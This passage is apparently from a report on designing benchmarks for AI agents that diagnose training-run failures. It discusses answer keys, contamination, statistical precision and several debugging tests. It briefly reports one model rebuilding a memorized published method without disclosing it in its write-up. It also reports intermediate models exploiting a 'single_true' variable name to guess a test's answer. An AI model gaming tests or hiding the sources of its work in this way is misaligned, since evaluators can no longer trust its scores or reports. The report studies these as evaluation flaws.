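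The usual remedy is to cause the fault on purpose so that the answer is known, but this doesn't guarantee a fair task either. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases, most of them with deliberate faults, and accepted only 348. In 56 of the rejected cases, neither a model nor an automatic check found any evidence of the labelled fault in the data. Another 69 had no clean period before the fault for comparison.

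Those 56 cases are about 10% of the total. At that rate, a 40-task test would include four tasks that nobody could solve from the evidence. An agent that reasoned perfectly would score 90%, and one that guessed the expected answers could score higher.

A good check on a logbook task would be to give its evidence package to two engineers who haven't seen the key. If neither reaches the recorded cause, the writer should drop the task or weaken the key. The key could also allow for diagnosis by elimination, which Kokolis and colleagues recommend. They list user code, system software and hardware as possible sources of an NCCL timeout. If the evidence rules out only user code, the key should accept an answer that keeps the other two open.

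### Has the model already read the logbook?

BigScience's chronicles and logs have been online since 2021, and Meta's OPT-175B logbook since 2022. Blog posts, course notes and forum threads have repeated their most interesting incidents. Any current model's training data may include this material, so the model could reproduce a diagnosis from memory even if it has been removed from the evidence package.

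New models can quickly spoil a test if their training data includes the answer. The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempt by a model that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Before Owen and Bye had finished writing up the results, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the original paper.

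One of these, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Its write-up didn't mention the method or disclose that it built on earlier work. The researchers could tell where the approach came from because Astra had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation, SDPO. They attribute most of its score to memorization. This happened even though the agents had no internet access.

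Even so, the newer models didn't fully solve the task, and neither did an older one, Fable 5, when the researchers gave it the paper. A model that knows the idea still has to implement it. Memory helps more on diagnosis tasks, because an agent that remembers "Slurm reused a node with a bad GPU" already has most of the answer to the ECC task.

Test writers can check for contamination in three ways. One is to ask the question without the evidence. For example, they can tell the agent only that training of a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 nodes has stopped, and ask why. If the agent mentions an ECC error followed by an out-of-memory error, it almost certainly remembers the case.

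A vague answer such as "a faulty GPU" is weak evidence that the model remembers the case, since that is the best guess for most clusters. Bi and colleagues note that audits got high scores on some collections of service failures without using any measurements from the systems. Those scores may not come from memory, because a test in which a few answers are very common would have the same effect. Asking for details that nobody could infer, such as the loss when the first job crashed, is a better test. A wrong answer still doesn't rule out memory, because the model might recognize the case only when it sees the actual log. The odd gradient norm of 17,224.723 could be enough to trigger recall.

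The writer can also change the case's date, iteration numbers and cluster size to test whether the agent depends on recognizing them. A stronger test changes the cause of the failure. In the ECC case, the second job could start with a much larger micro-batch, create the model and then run out of memory on the first batch. An agent that still blamed a bad node would be repeating the diagnosis from the original case.

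These changes have to be consistent. A larger micro-batch would also change the memory readings, the settings printed in the log and the point at which the job failed. If the writer missed one, the agent could reasonably distrust the evidence. Running the altered case for real is safer, and it is affordable for small faults. For SmolLM3's seed bug, a writer could produce one set of logs with the bug and another in which something else causes the higher loss.

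The third check compares an agent's scores on records from before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data end. A large drop on the newer records would suggest that it had memorized some of the older ones. But newer records can be harder for other reasons. When Hu and colleagues repeated 18 comparisons between methods on a second collection of failures from the same applications, 6 reversed. Most of these reversals came from one method's response to a type of measurement that only the second collection included, not from contamination.

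There are also too few new records. Argonne's notes from May 2026 are recent enough for some models, but nobody established the cause of the hang they describe. A record also stays new only until developers train the next model on it. Tasks kept private would stay useful longer. Companies could supply them from their own unpublished failures, but outsiders could not then check the answer keys.

### How many tasks would be enough?

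Even with perfect keys and no contamination, 40 tasks give an imprecise score. If the tasks are independent and the agent's accuracy is *p*, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) for *n* tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{40}}\approx 0.079$$

The standard error is about 8 percentage points. The 95% range extends roughly twice that on either side, so the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be between 35% and 65%. At the bottom of that range, the agent would do no better on Llama 3's mix of failures than one that always blamed a faulty GPU.

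The comparison of old and new records would be even less precise. With 20 tasks in each group, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 16 points, so a drop of less than about 30 points could easily be due to chance.

The calculation also assumes that each task is a fresh trial, which isn't true of incidents from a single run. In the 13B run, all the cases have the same log format, the same code and the same misleading gradient norm. An agent that works out one of these quirks gains on every task it affects. With *m* tasks from each run and a correlation ρ between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of

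$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 40 tasks come from four runs, ten from each, and the correlation is 0.2. This value is only illustrative, since nobody has measured it for training logs. The standard error then rises by a factor of 1.67, from 8 to 13 points, and the test is about as precise as one with 14 independent tasks.

Several versions of one incident would add even less. Letting the agent try each task several times gives a better estimate of its performance on those tasks, but not on others. The 250 answers per model in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, for example, come from only 50 cases.

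Comparing two agents on the same tasks is somewhat easier, since only the tasks on which their results differ matter. But suppose one agent solves seven tasks that the other fails, and fails three that the other solves. It leads by 10 points, yet ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. Bi and colleagues had 90 cases, and one of their methods led another by 5.9 points with the same model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

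An agent's lead on the whole test may also come from just one training run. In their data on service failures, Hu and colleagues found that when one method's average lead was larger than the variation in that lead between systems, it held on every system in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the average lead was smaller than that variation, it reversed on at least one system in 6 of 8. A test built from logbooks should therefore report each agent's result on every task, grouped by training run. This can be done without publishing the tasks.

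## What have tests built from real incidents found?

OpenAI has the test most similar to one that might be built from a training logbook. It scores its models on problems that delayed its own research, including some that affected large training runs. Those problems are private, but other researchers have published tests built from past software failures. Most of these tests don't involve GPUs, but their designers faced the same questions about what evidence to supply and who decides the right answer.

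### OpenAI's private tests

The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's 2025 report on the model's safety and capabilities, describes a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA). It consists of 20 research and engineering problems, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The name refers to how long the problems took to solve, which was more than a day for a team at the company. The model gets the code and the files the run produced, and must diagnose and explain a problem such as an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug.

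GPT-5's reasoning model had the best score in that card, 2%. Solving one problem out of 20 would give 5%, so the 2% must be an average over repeated attempts or include partial credit. OpenAI reports it as pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, but doesn't say in its description of the test who or what marked the answers. GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in open-source software, so OPQA looked like evidence that this kind of diagnosis was far harder than ordinary bug fixing.

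That evidence turned out to be weak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a review of OPQA found problems no model could have solved under the test's conditions, and that the company dropped the test. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. If ten of the 20 problems were unsolvable, a perfect model would have scored 50%.

The replacement arrived with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It covers 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. It also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour by a model, or a faulty training environment, without a hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which is 32 out of 41, so there is probably no partial credit for a bug. With so few tasks, the uncertainty from chance alone spans roughly 65% to 90%.

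The two scores, 2% and 78%, can't be compared directly to measure a year's progress, because the newer bugs originally took less time to solve and presumably all of them are solvable. OpenAI also places Astra's result below its threshold for High capability, the level at which it would apply stronger safeguards. None of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached that level for AI self-improvement either.

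Outsiders can't examine the bugs, the evidence or the answer keys, so they can't tell whether an agent earns credit for a correct explanation or only for a working repair. They also can't tell whether any of the 41 bugs involved a hang or a hardware fault on a large cluster. Keeping the problems private protects them from ordinary contamination, but the company that writes them also trains the models, so outsiders have to trust it to keep the problems out of training.

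In another test that OpenAI retired, the model had to predict which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out that only one would, because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true". A logbook task could leak its answer in the same way through the name of a folder or log file.

### Finding the faulty code

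Jiang and colleagues built DistDebug-Bench from bug reports on 11 distributed systems, which are programs such as databases that run across many machines. Each of the 120 tasks gives the agent the original report, any logs that came with it, and the code from just before the fix. The agent must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people independently marked these blocks by studying the fix, then resolved their disagreements. The final answer key has 219 blocks, and half are no more than four lines long.

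GPT-6 Astra did best, finding on average 72.6% of the faulty blocks for each bug and 86.1% of the files that contained them. But only 46% of the blocks it named were in the answer key, so an engineer who followed its diagnosis would have spent much of the time reading code that was not at fault. Its score also varied by more than 20 points across three attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs.

Astra's results depended heavily on what the bug report contained. When the report named the faulty function but had no usable stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress at a crash), Astra found 94.8% of the blocks. When the report mentioned none of the faulty code and had no stack trace, it found 65.6%. An OPT-175B logbook entry such as "Node down" gives an agent even less information.

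Jiang and colleagues attribute many errors to tunnel vision, in which an agent settles on the first plausible explanation and keeps pursuing it. They found that of 124 runs, most of them with older models, only 26 ended with an answer outside the first two source files the agent had opened. This measurement is weak evidence of tunnel vision, because an agent that starts in the right file has no reason to leave it. Only 9 of those 26 runs succeeded, compared with 71 of the other 98, probably because the agents that moved on were working on harder bugs.

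The individual cases are more convincing. One task involves a failure in ZooKeeper, a program that helps servers coordinate. Both successful and unsuccessful runs opened the right log file early. The successful runs searched it for "Exception" and found the error that mattered. The others read particular line numbers or searched for messages about how the servers choose a leader, and found only temporary errors. The misleading gradient norms in the 13B training run's log could easily lead to the same mistake.

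The designers also had to stop agents from looking up the answer. In 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts, the bug's original identifier appeared in the agent's reasoning or in the files it read. Removing all later changes from the code's history cut this to 4. Information the model retained from training is harder to remove. It could still name about a fifth of the faulty functions from the bug report alone, without access to the code, so it must have retained something about these projects.

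Scoring by location can give no credit to a mostly correct diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues reread 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that had scored zero and found that 16 were wrong or incomplete. The other four correctly reconstructed how the failure happened and differed only in which point in the chain they blamed.

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring repairs. The researchers collected 60 past bugs from 13 distributed systems and wrote a hidden test for each, which had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code. Five researchers reviewed every case. Any repair that passes the hidden test counts, even if it differs from the original fix. On the 31 hardest bugs, the best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, repaired 51.6% from a description of the symptoms. This result isn't comparable with Astra's 72.6% on DistDebug-Bench, because the tasks and scoring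 differ and Astra is a much newer model.

A hidden test would be too lenient for some training failures. For example, if it checked only whether BLOOM's training run still hung, an agent could pass by suggesting `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1`, which stopped the hang without revealing its cause.

### How much the evidence matters

Yan and colleagues ran every task a second time with one to three short files of extra evidence, containing logs, stack traces or notes on the code. The files had a median length of about 320 tokens. On the hardest bugs, the ten models' average success rate rose from 31.0% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 reached 67.7%. Success rates rose most for weaker models. Claude Opus 4.6 improved less, from 51.6% to 64.5%, but used 61% fewer tokens.

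Part of this gain may come from hindsight. A language model wrote the files under instructions to leave out the fix and any direct pointer to it. Yet one published example identifies a single function by file and line number and describes the suspicious way it uses a value. An engineer would have that note only after looking in the right place. The excerpts in the BigScience chronicles raise the same problem. *DDBench* doesn't test the logs, traces and notes separately, so the gain from raw evidence alone is unknown.

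Accurate evidence can also mislead. In one case, a test of the Kvrocks database reported that disk use had grown past a 512 MB threshold. The fault was a stuck process that should have been copying data to another server. But Kvrocks has a log file with a default limit of 512 MB, and Claude Opus 4.6 focused on the matching number. It spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code and never repaired the copying process.

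Across all ten models, the extra files turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. Each model tried each bug only once with the files and once without, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

Some logs are too long to read. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) compared 11 ways of preparing logs for a language model, using 35 real failures from GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests software. The median log had about 5,000 lines, and the longest had more than 200,000. Three models each gave one answer per case, and a program scored each answer from 0 to 1 for identifying the type of failure, the key signals and the relevant files.

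| What the model received | Average tokens per case | Score, one answer | Score, with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full log | 275,000 | 0.353 | 0.688 |
| The last 200 lines | 6,100 | 0.614 | 0.710 |
| Lines matching a search for typical failure messages | 88,000 | 0.639 | 0.722 |
| The same search, with a shorter extract if the result was too long | 20,000 | 0.670 | 0.747 |
| A heavily compressed log | 810 | 0.249 | 0.689 |

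Models did badly with the full log partly because they tended to give no answer when they received more than about 120,000 tokens, so newer models that accept longer inputs might do better. Heavy compression led to even worse results and made the models confidently wrong in about 13% of cases. Searching for failure messages could also produce too much text, because some programs routinely print words like "error" and "failed". For one log of 31,000 lines, the search alone returned 161,000 tokens.

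When one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also search the original log over up to five turns, nearly all the differences disappeared (last column). A writer of logbook tasks who gives the agent the complete files and a search tool therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which lines matter. Cutting the log beforehand would be risky for the ECC crash in particular, because the last 200 lines of the second job's output would contain the out-of-memory error but nothing about the memory fault that had stopped the first job.

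The exact ranking is less reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the answer key, and only Oin checked it. Oin also warns that adding more cases could shift the averages by 0.05, enough to reorder most of the better methods.

### Faults caused on purpose

The tests with the best-documented answer keys use staged incidents rather than real ones. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* includes two such tests, AIOps2025 with 400 cases and RCA100 with 103, built from faults that the researchers caused in two demonstration web shops. To make the answer keys, programs first picked out possible evidence. Three reliability engineers then revised it independently, and a senior engineer resolved their disagreements.

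These experts were necessary even though the researchers knew which fault they had caused. Sometimes the system recovered by itself with no visible effect, and sometimes the traces were too faint for an expert to follow. At other times the fault turned into a different one, as when heavy processor load led the operating system to kill a program for using too much memory. The researchers discarded many cases for such reasons and based the answer key on what an expert should be able to see in the data, and an answer key for a logbook needs to follow the same rule.

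Both tests score the location of the fault, its type and the reasoning, but weight them differently. In AIOps2025, location and type are worth 40 points each, and brevity and coverage of the expected evidence 10 each. An agent that got every location and type right in five steps or fewer would score 90 without citing any of the expected evidence, so lucky guesses are hard to detect from the score. RCA100 gives 30 points for reasoning, most of which depend on numbers. In one case, the agent must cite an error count of at least 882 at a particular service. More than 6,000 teams entered competitions based on the two tests, but the paper reports none of their scores, so it doesn't show how hard the cases are or which mistakes agents make.

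Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, caused faults in training itself. They studied reinforcement fine-tuning, a stage after the main training run in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them and learns to produce higher-scoring ones. On a server with eight GPUs, they created 768 faulty runs with 16 types of fault, such as updates that nearly stop while the job appears to continue, or inflated scores. They also recorded 11 healthy runs.

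The fault detector has an F1 score of 88% on the obvious faults and 74% on the subtle ones. (F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of faults that were caught.) A program that always raised the alarm would score 98% on the obvious faults, because the test has 320 obviously faulty runs and only 11 healthy ones. The published rates are consistent with a single false alarm, but 11 healthy runs are too few to show how often the detector would interrupt a normal run.

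Naming the type of fault is a better test, because random guessing among 16 types would be right only about 6% of the time. The program's average F1 across the types was 86% for obvious faults and 42% for subtle ones. It is a specialized classifier that works from training metrics, so these scores don't show how well a language model would do. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept a faulty run only if its metrics matched the pattern they expected from that fault. This makes the types easier to tell apart than in practice.

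A language model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, attempted only the repairs. It received the diagnosis, changed the training settings and ran the job again. The abnormality score fell in 46.25% of cases, which matches 37 out of 80, and in the median case the abnormality got slightly worse. Scores vary between runs, so if an unchanged rerun is as likely to score lower as higher, it would count as a success about half the time. Rerunning some of the faulty jobs without any changes would have provided a fair comparison.

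Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier system, L4, for failures of a whole cluster. L4 compares logs from different jobs, nodes and times to find the faulty nodes and the log lines that indicate the failure. This would suit the ECC crash, which can only be explained by comparing two jobs.

| Test | Cases | Who set the answer key | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPQA | 20 real problems at OpenAI | Not public | 2% in GPT-5's system card |
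| OpenAI's newer debugging test | 41 real bugs | Not public | 78% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| DistDebug-Bench | 120 real bugs | Three people per case | 72.6% of faulty blocks (GPT-6 Astra) |
| DDBench | 60 real bugs | A hidden test for each, reviewed by five researchers | On the 31 hardest: 51.6%, or 67.7% with extra evidence |
| LogDx-CI | 35 real build failures | A language model's draft, checked by one person | 0.749 out of 1, with search tools |
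| AIOps2025 and RCA100 | 503 deliberate faults | Three engineers and a senior engineer | Not reported |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | 768 deliberate faults | The known fault, checked by a program | 86% on obvious faults and 42% on subtle ones, by a classifier |

### What carries over to training logbooks

Several of these design choices need only documents and people's time, so they would work for logbooks. Others require a system the test writer can rerun, or measurements that nobody published.

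| Design choice | Could a logbook task use it? |
|---|---|
| Several experts set the key independently | Yes, if they read the full evidence |
| Experts try to solve each task before anyone publishes scores | Yes |
| The agent searches complete logs | Yes for BigScience's runs, but the OPT-175B logbook is a chronicle with brief entries |
| The agent must cite particular numbers | Yes, for anything the training program printed |
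| The key marks faulty lines of code | Only for software faults with a known fix |
| A hidden test checks the repair | Only for faults that appear on a few GPUs |
| The writer repeats the failure to confirm its effects | Only for faults that are cheap to reproduce |
| The agent compares measurements from every machine | No for most of the logbooks |

OPQA is the strongest argument for checking that tasks are solvable. OpenAI had the original code, the run files and easy access to the people who had solved the problems, yet it still included some problems that no model could solve. The writer of a logbook task usually has only what the engineers chose to publish. Rereading a sample of the answers that score zero, as Jiang and colleagues did, also takes little work and would reveal an answer key that rejects correct diagnoses.

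RCA100's numerical checks would suit training logs. For the ECC crash, the answer key could require an agent to cite the healthy loss of 2.64 as evidence against exploding gradients. The agent could find that number only in the log or in its memory of the case. Such a check should be worth more than AIOps2025's 10 points out of 100, but the answer key would have to accept other evidence for the same conclusion.

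Measurements from individual machines are the hardest to replace. In AIOps2025, 62.5% of the cases need at least two kinds of data, such as logs and performance measurements, and 31% need three. BigScience's records lack the system logs from each node. Lablup's measurements would be detailed enough for a test like RCA100, but Lablup can't release them.

Marking faulty code or testing a repair would work for a few software faults. For the 13B run's oversized layer files, a hidden test could check the size of a saved file. For SmolLM3's seed bug, it could start a small model on two GPUs and check that the two halves of each layer begin with independent weights. Any correct repair would pass these tests, and one that only hid the symptom would fail.

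## What parts of diagnosis would such tasks leave out?

### Tests that nobody ran

An engineer facing a live failure can run a test, swap a node or add a measurement and see what happens. A logbook holds only the results of tests its engineers chose to run, so an agent working from it can't follow a different line of inquiry very far.

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a long investigation of this kind by ByteDance's engineers, who were training on more than 10,000 GPUs. Each training step gradually took longer. Timers built into the program showed that the GPUs' computing time stayed constant, so the extra time had to come from communication. The network's bandwidth was also stable, which suggested that some GPUs were starting a collective operation late and making the others wait.

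The engineers then ran a smaller job with only two GPUs in each data-parallel group. One GPU would lag for a while, then overtake the other by a growing margin, which is hard to reconcile with a single slow machine. The engineers traced the drift to specific code, including irregular garbage collection (clearing memory that a program no longer needs). After they changed or removed that code, they saw no further significant slowdown.

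Suppose a test writer turned this into a task, and an agent proposed switching off garbage collection on half the machines and comparing the two halves. The test is sensible, and perhaps quicker than the engineers' own, but nobody ran it, so no file contains the result. Running it later may not help, because, as Wang points out, offline health tests lose the workload and operating conditions that triggered a failure.

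A test writer can still give credit for a good proposal by having engineers judge whether the proposed test would separate the leading explanations, whatever its result. This would score the agent's choice of test but not its response to a surprise, and in ByteDance's case a surprising result moved the investigation forward.

### An hour of a thousand idle GPUs

An agent can spend any amount of time on a written case, but engineers on a live run have to decide whether a diagnosis is worth the delay. The OPT-175B team put the cost of idle nodes at $2,500 an hour.

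Suppose a job on a cluster of that size, about 1,000 GPUs, crashes without a clear cause. The engineers can restart it at once or leave the GPUs idle while they investigate. The example rests on these assumptions:

- A restart takes half an hour. Lablup measured a median of 31 minutes to load the checkpoint and data.
- An immediate restart clears the fault with probability *p*.
- If it doesn't, the new job fails after *w* hours, and the engineers then investigate.
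- An investigation takes *d* hours, always finds the fault, and ends with a restart that works.

The progress lost in the original crash is the same either way, so it drops out. Investigating first costs *d* + 0.5 hours. Restarting first costs, on average,

$$0.5+(1-p)(w+d+0.5)$$

so restarting first is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{w+0.5}{w+d+0.5}$$

| Length of investigation | When the new job fails | Restart first if its chance of success is above |
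|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | At once | 75% |
| 1 hour | At once | 33% |
| 1 hour | After 1 hour | 60% |
| 2 hours | At once | 20% |
| 8 hours | After 1 hour | 16% |

In Lablup's data, the first automatic retry resumed training in 3 of 12 cases (25%). If an unsuccessful restart fails immediately, investigating first for an hour is slightly better, at 1.5 hours (about $3,750) against 1.63 hours (about $4,100) for restarting first. If the investigation takes two hours, restarting first is better by a similar margin. If an agent could find the fault in ten minutes, investigating first would be worthwhile in most cases, so the agent's speed matters as well as its accuracy.

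The assumption that an investigation always succeeds is optimistic. Wang cites a finding from ByteDance that locating a faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days. After a wrong diagnosis, engineers may remove a healthy node or restart the run on the faulty one.

The chance that a restart will work also falls with each failure, because a passing fault would probably have cleared. Lablup reports that its failed retry chains used 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. The training time was 1,294 hours, so the 35 must be hours of the whole job, not of individual GPUs, which comes to nearly 17,000 GPU-hours on 480 GPUs. The recovery script that Foreman describes limits this waste by stopping after two attempts that don't complete a single training step.

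A logbook records the outcome of one choice and usually gives no estimate of the probability *p*. A test writer could put the costs in the prompt, but also giving *p* would reduce the task to arithmetic. It would be better to give the agent a record of the cluster's recent failures and let it estimate *p*. Engineers could then score the agent's decision by what was reasonable at the time, since a good decision can turn out badly.

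### Failures nobody noticed

A chronicle entry begins when someone notices a problem. Silent data corruption may never reach that point, because the run carries on.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured what this does to a model. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 nodes that had failed its tests for silent corruption, some of which had been healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training. The researchers paired each one with a healthy node and trained the same model on both at once. They fixed the order of the instructions so that two healthy nodes always produced identical numbers, and any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

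Errors build up during training, so the researchers made three comparisons. In two of them, they regularly overwrote the unhealthy node's numbers with correct ones.

| What they compared | When they corrected the unhealthy node | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the parts of each layer | After each part | 12 of the 15 nodes made errors; on the worst, almost 3% of the values from one part were wrong |
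| Gradients | After each training step | The error was at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient |
| Loss and weights | Never | The loss curves matched, but the weights drifted apart |

The 5.1% is the largest value, over all steps *j* and all 15 nodes, of

$$\frac{\lVert g'_j-g_j\rVert}{\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

where *g′* is the gradient from the unhealthy node and *g* the one from its healthy partner.

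The drift in the weights did not necessarily make the models worse. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the unhealthy nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's, and the corruption changed no more answers than shuffling the training data differently did. But on one node, the loss spiked near the end of training on one question set, and the finished model got none of that set's questions right, while the healthy node's model scored 90.8%.

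In the pre-training experiment, the loss on the unhealthy nodes matched the loss on the healthy node, so even a complete training log would have shown nothing wrong. Ma and colleagues could see the drift only because they had trained an identical model on healthy hardware. Nobody trains a second copy of a 400-billion-parameter model for comparison, so the six cases of silent corruption in Meta's Llama 3 table are the ones Meta noticed, and the true number could be higher.

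The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a large run, because each model trained entirely on one bad node rather than on one bad node among thousands of good ones. The researchers saw no loss spikes in pre-training, but the experiment ended too early to settle whether corruption causes them.

Tasks built from written cases would also leave out the possibility that looking for a fault could make it go away. One node produced wrong gradients at every step when the researchers corrected it once per step. When they compared and corrected every part of every layer, the same node made errors only rarely. They think the extra communication left the chips less busy, which reduced the errors. An agent that added detailed logging to a live run could likewise suppress the fault it was looking for.

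A faulty node can also pass tests. Node 2 made no errors in the layer-by-layer comparison, and models fine-tuned on it gave exactly the same answers to three sets of questions as those fine-tuned on the healthy node. Yet Node 2 produced slightly wrong gradients in pre-training.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports on small GPT-2 models trained with simulated permanent GPU faults. In one of its four failure patterns, "silent degradation", a run finishes without obvious signs of instability. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, warn that corruption can look like harmless numerical noise. They propose watching for suspicious weight updates and repeating the latest step when one appears. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, repeat the calculations most likely to do lasting damage and monitor others, which adds 1.65 to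 6.76% to the running time. On 1,000 GPUs, that is equivalent to losing 16 to 63 of them. These methods could produce better evidence for future records, but they can't add evidence to the old logbooks.

Test writers can partly make up for the gap by using faults that engineers noticed late, such as SmolLM3's seed bug or BLOOM's drifting layer norms. They could end the log given to the agent before anyone suspected a problem, and mix in stretches of log from healthy periods. The agent would then have to decide whether anything was wrong. If corruption left no trace in the log, the agent could at most ask for a comparison on other hardware.

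### What gets written down and published

People write pages about puzzling failures but record routine ones in short entries or not at all. The MegaScale paper by Jiang and colleagues describes a run that restarted more than 100 times over several weeks. Software found and fixed over 90% of the faults automatically. The paper describes only three problems in detail, which it calls "intriguing": the gradual slowdown, a few machines that were about 10% slower than the rest, and network cards that kept briefly dropping out.

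All three accounts under the heading "Problems Discovered and Fixed" end with a remedy that helped. In BigScience's chronicle of its 13-billion-parameter run, six of the ten incidents had no confirmed cause. An agent tested only on polished accounts like ByteDance's would rarely face a case where it should stop and say it doesn't know.

Companies also choose what to release. ByteDance's papers present the company's own systems, and their case studies mostly show those systems working. Foreman's slides present Argonne's silent hang as a success for the program that detected it. These accounts may be accurate, but a company has less reason to publish a failure that its tools couldn't diagnose for a week. It may also have no right to publish, as Lablup's contracts show.

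A test built from these sources would contain too many unusual faults, which would make it harder than everyday diagnosis, and too few that can't be diagnosed, which would make it easier. Weighting the tasks by published failure counts would help only with the unusual faults. It would be better to sample crashes at random from a complete set of logs, such as BLOOM's, and include those that nobody explained. For most of the unexplained crashes, the correct answer would be "not enough evidence."

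### Work that software now does

OPT-175B's engineers often tested and replaced nodes by hand. MegaScale, described in a 2024 paper, automated much of this work. A program on each node sent regular status messages. If the messages stopped or contained certain errors, the system paused training, tested the nodes, replaced the bad ones and resumed from a checkpoint. Detection and testing took less than ten minutes on average. People still had to investigate when network traffic fell but didn't stop.

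ByteDance's later system, ByteRobust, can handle more failures without a diagnosis. Wan and colleagues describe its guiding principle as "rapid isolation, not precise localization". If a live check points clearly to one machine, the system removes it. Otherwise it stops the job and runs tests. If every machine passes, it restarts the job unchanged, and if that fails, it undoes recent code changes. As a last resort, it replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines.

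The replay uses a neat piece of arithmetic. The system numbers the machines from 0 and divides them into *n* groups of *m*, in two different ways. Machine *x* belongs to group *a* in one round and group *b* in the other:

$$a=\left\lfloor\frac{x}{m}\right\rfloor,\qquad b=x\bmod n$$

With 24 machines, *m* = 4 and *n* = 6, machine 13 is in group 3 in the first replay and group 1 in the second. No other machine is in both groups, so if the fault appears in both, machine 13 is the faulty one. This works only if one machine is faulty and the fault recurs during both replays. It also requires the actual machines, so an agent with only a logbook could propose the replay but not carry it out.

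Wan and colleagues report how often each method resolved a failure in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each:

| Method | Share of failures resolved |
|---|---|
| Remove a machine identified by live checks | 32.5% |
| Restart unchanged | 22.7% |
| Undo recent code changes | 9.2% |
| Replay on groups of machines | 1.2% |

These add up to about 66%. Tests on the stopped job and the removal of whole groups of suspect machines presumably account for much of the rest. Engineers may never learn the cause of a failure that goes away after an unchanged restart, so nearly a quarter of these failures would make poor diagnosis tasks however well ByteDance recorded them.

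One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training, while OPT-175B lost an estimated third to more than half of its time. A test based on OPT-175B's node swaps would therefore measure a skill that large companies now need from people much less often.

The work left for people is slower and less routine. In one case, a job hung during model evaluation, and ByteRobust removed six machines and resumed training on spares. Engineers then needed several days of background stress tests to establish that two of the six had defective processor cores. When undoing a code change gets a job running again, the team responsible still has to find the bug. Losses that turned into NaN took an average of 71 minutes to resolve, compared with about a minute and a half for CUDA errors.

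The diagnostic tools are also imperfect. NVIDIA's hardware test caught only 70% of silent corruption in ByteDance's clusters. The test also once slowed training because it removed a limit that engineers had set on the GPUs' clock speed. The three Llama 3 incidents that needed significant manual work may have been just as instructive, but Meta didn't describe them.

Old cases can still test reasoning, such as whether an agent connects the two error messages in the ECC crash, even if a modern system would have replaced the node before anyone looked. But the agent's score would be weak evidence of how much time it could save on a current cluster. Newer tasks should start where the automation stops, for example by telling the agent that six machines were removed and asking which are faulty and why.

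Automation also makes it harder to write a correct answer key. When ByteRobust removes a group of eight machines, usually only one or two are faulty, so a key that listed every removed machine as faulty would be mostly wrong. The system also holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure or until a set time, such as 24 hours, has passed. A restart can therefore change both the machines and the code, and if the job then runs well, it's unclear which change helped.

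### People outside the logbook

Another organisation often does part of the diagnosis, as with BigScience's ECC crash and Lablup's storage bottleneck. The machines in Meta's logbook belonged to Microsoft Azure, according to *opt 175b*, a page in Lockwood's online notes, so the final diagnosis of a broken node may be in Microsoft's repair records.

This is common with hardware. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Ma and colleagues couldn't physically examine their 15 faulty nodes, which were due to go back into service after repair. They could measure the nodes' errors but couldn't identify which component was responsible.

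Private chat holds some of the reasoning too, as it may have done for the OPT-175B entry about swapping out node 68.

A task can at least test whether an agent knows whom to ask and what to send them. For the ECC crash, a useful message to the administrators would include both job numbers, the time of each crash and the exact memory error. A language model could play the administrator if it had real answers to give.

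### Better records or a live system

Better record-keeping could fill some of these gaps at little cost. The rest depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

| Missing from current records | What engineers could record | What would still need a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Untried tests | Tests they considered and why they rejected them | The results of those tests |
| Cost and time | The length of each outage and the options open at the time | The outcome of the other options |
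| Unnoticed failures | Regular comparisons of the same calculation on different nodes | Faults that appear only under a particular workload |
| Routine and unexplained failures | A line for every failure, including those with no known cause | Nothing, if the entries and logs are complete |
| Current methods | Every automatic action, and what later tests found | Practice with the recovery tools |
| Outside knowledge | Relevant messages and repair reports | Answers to new questions |

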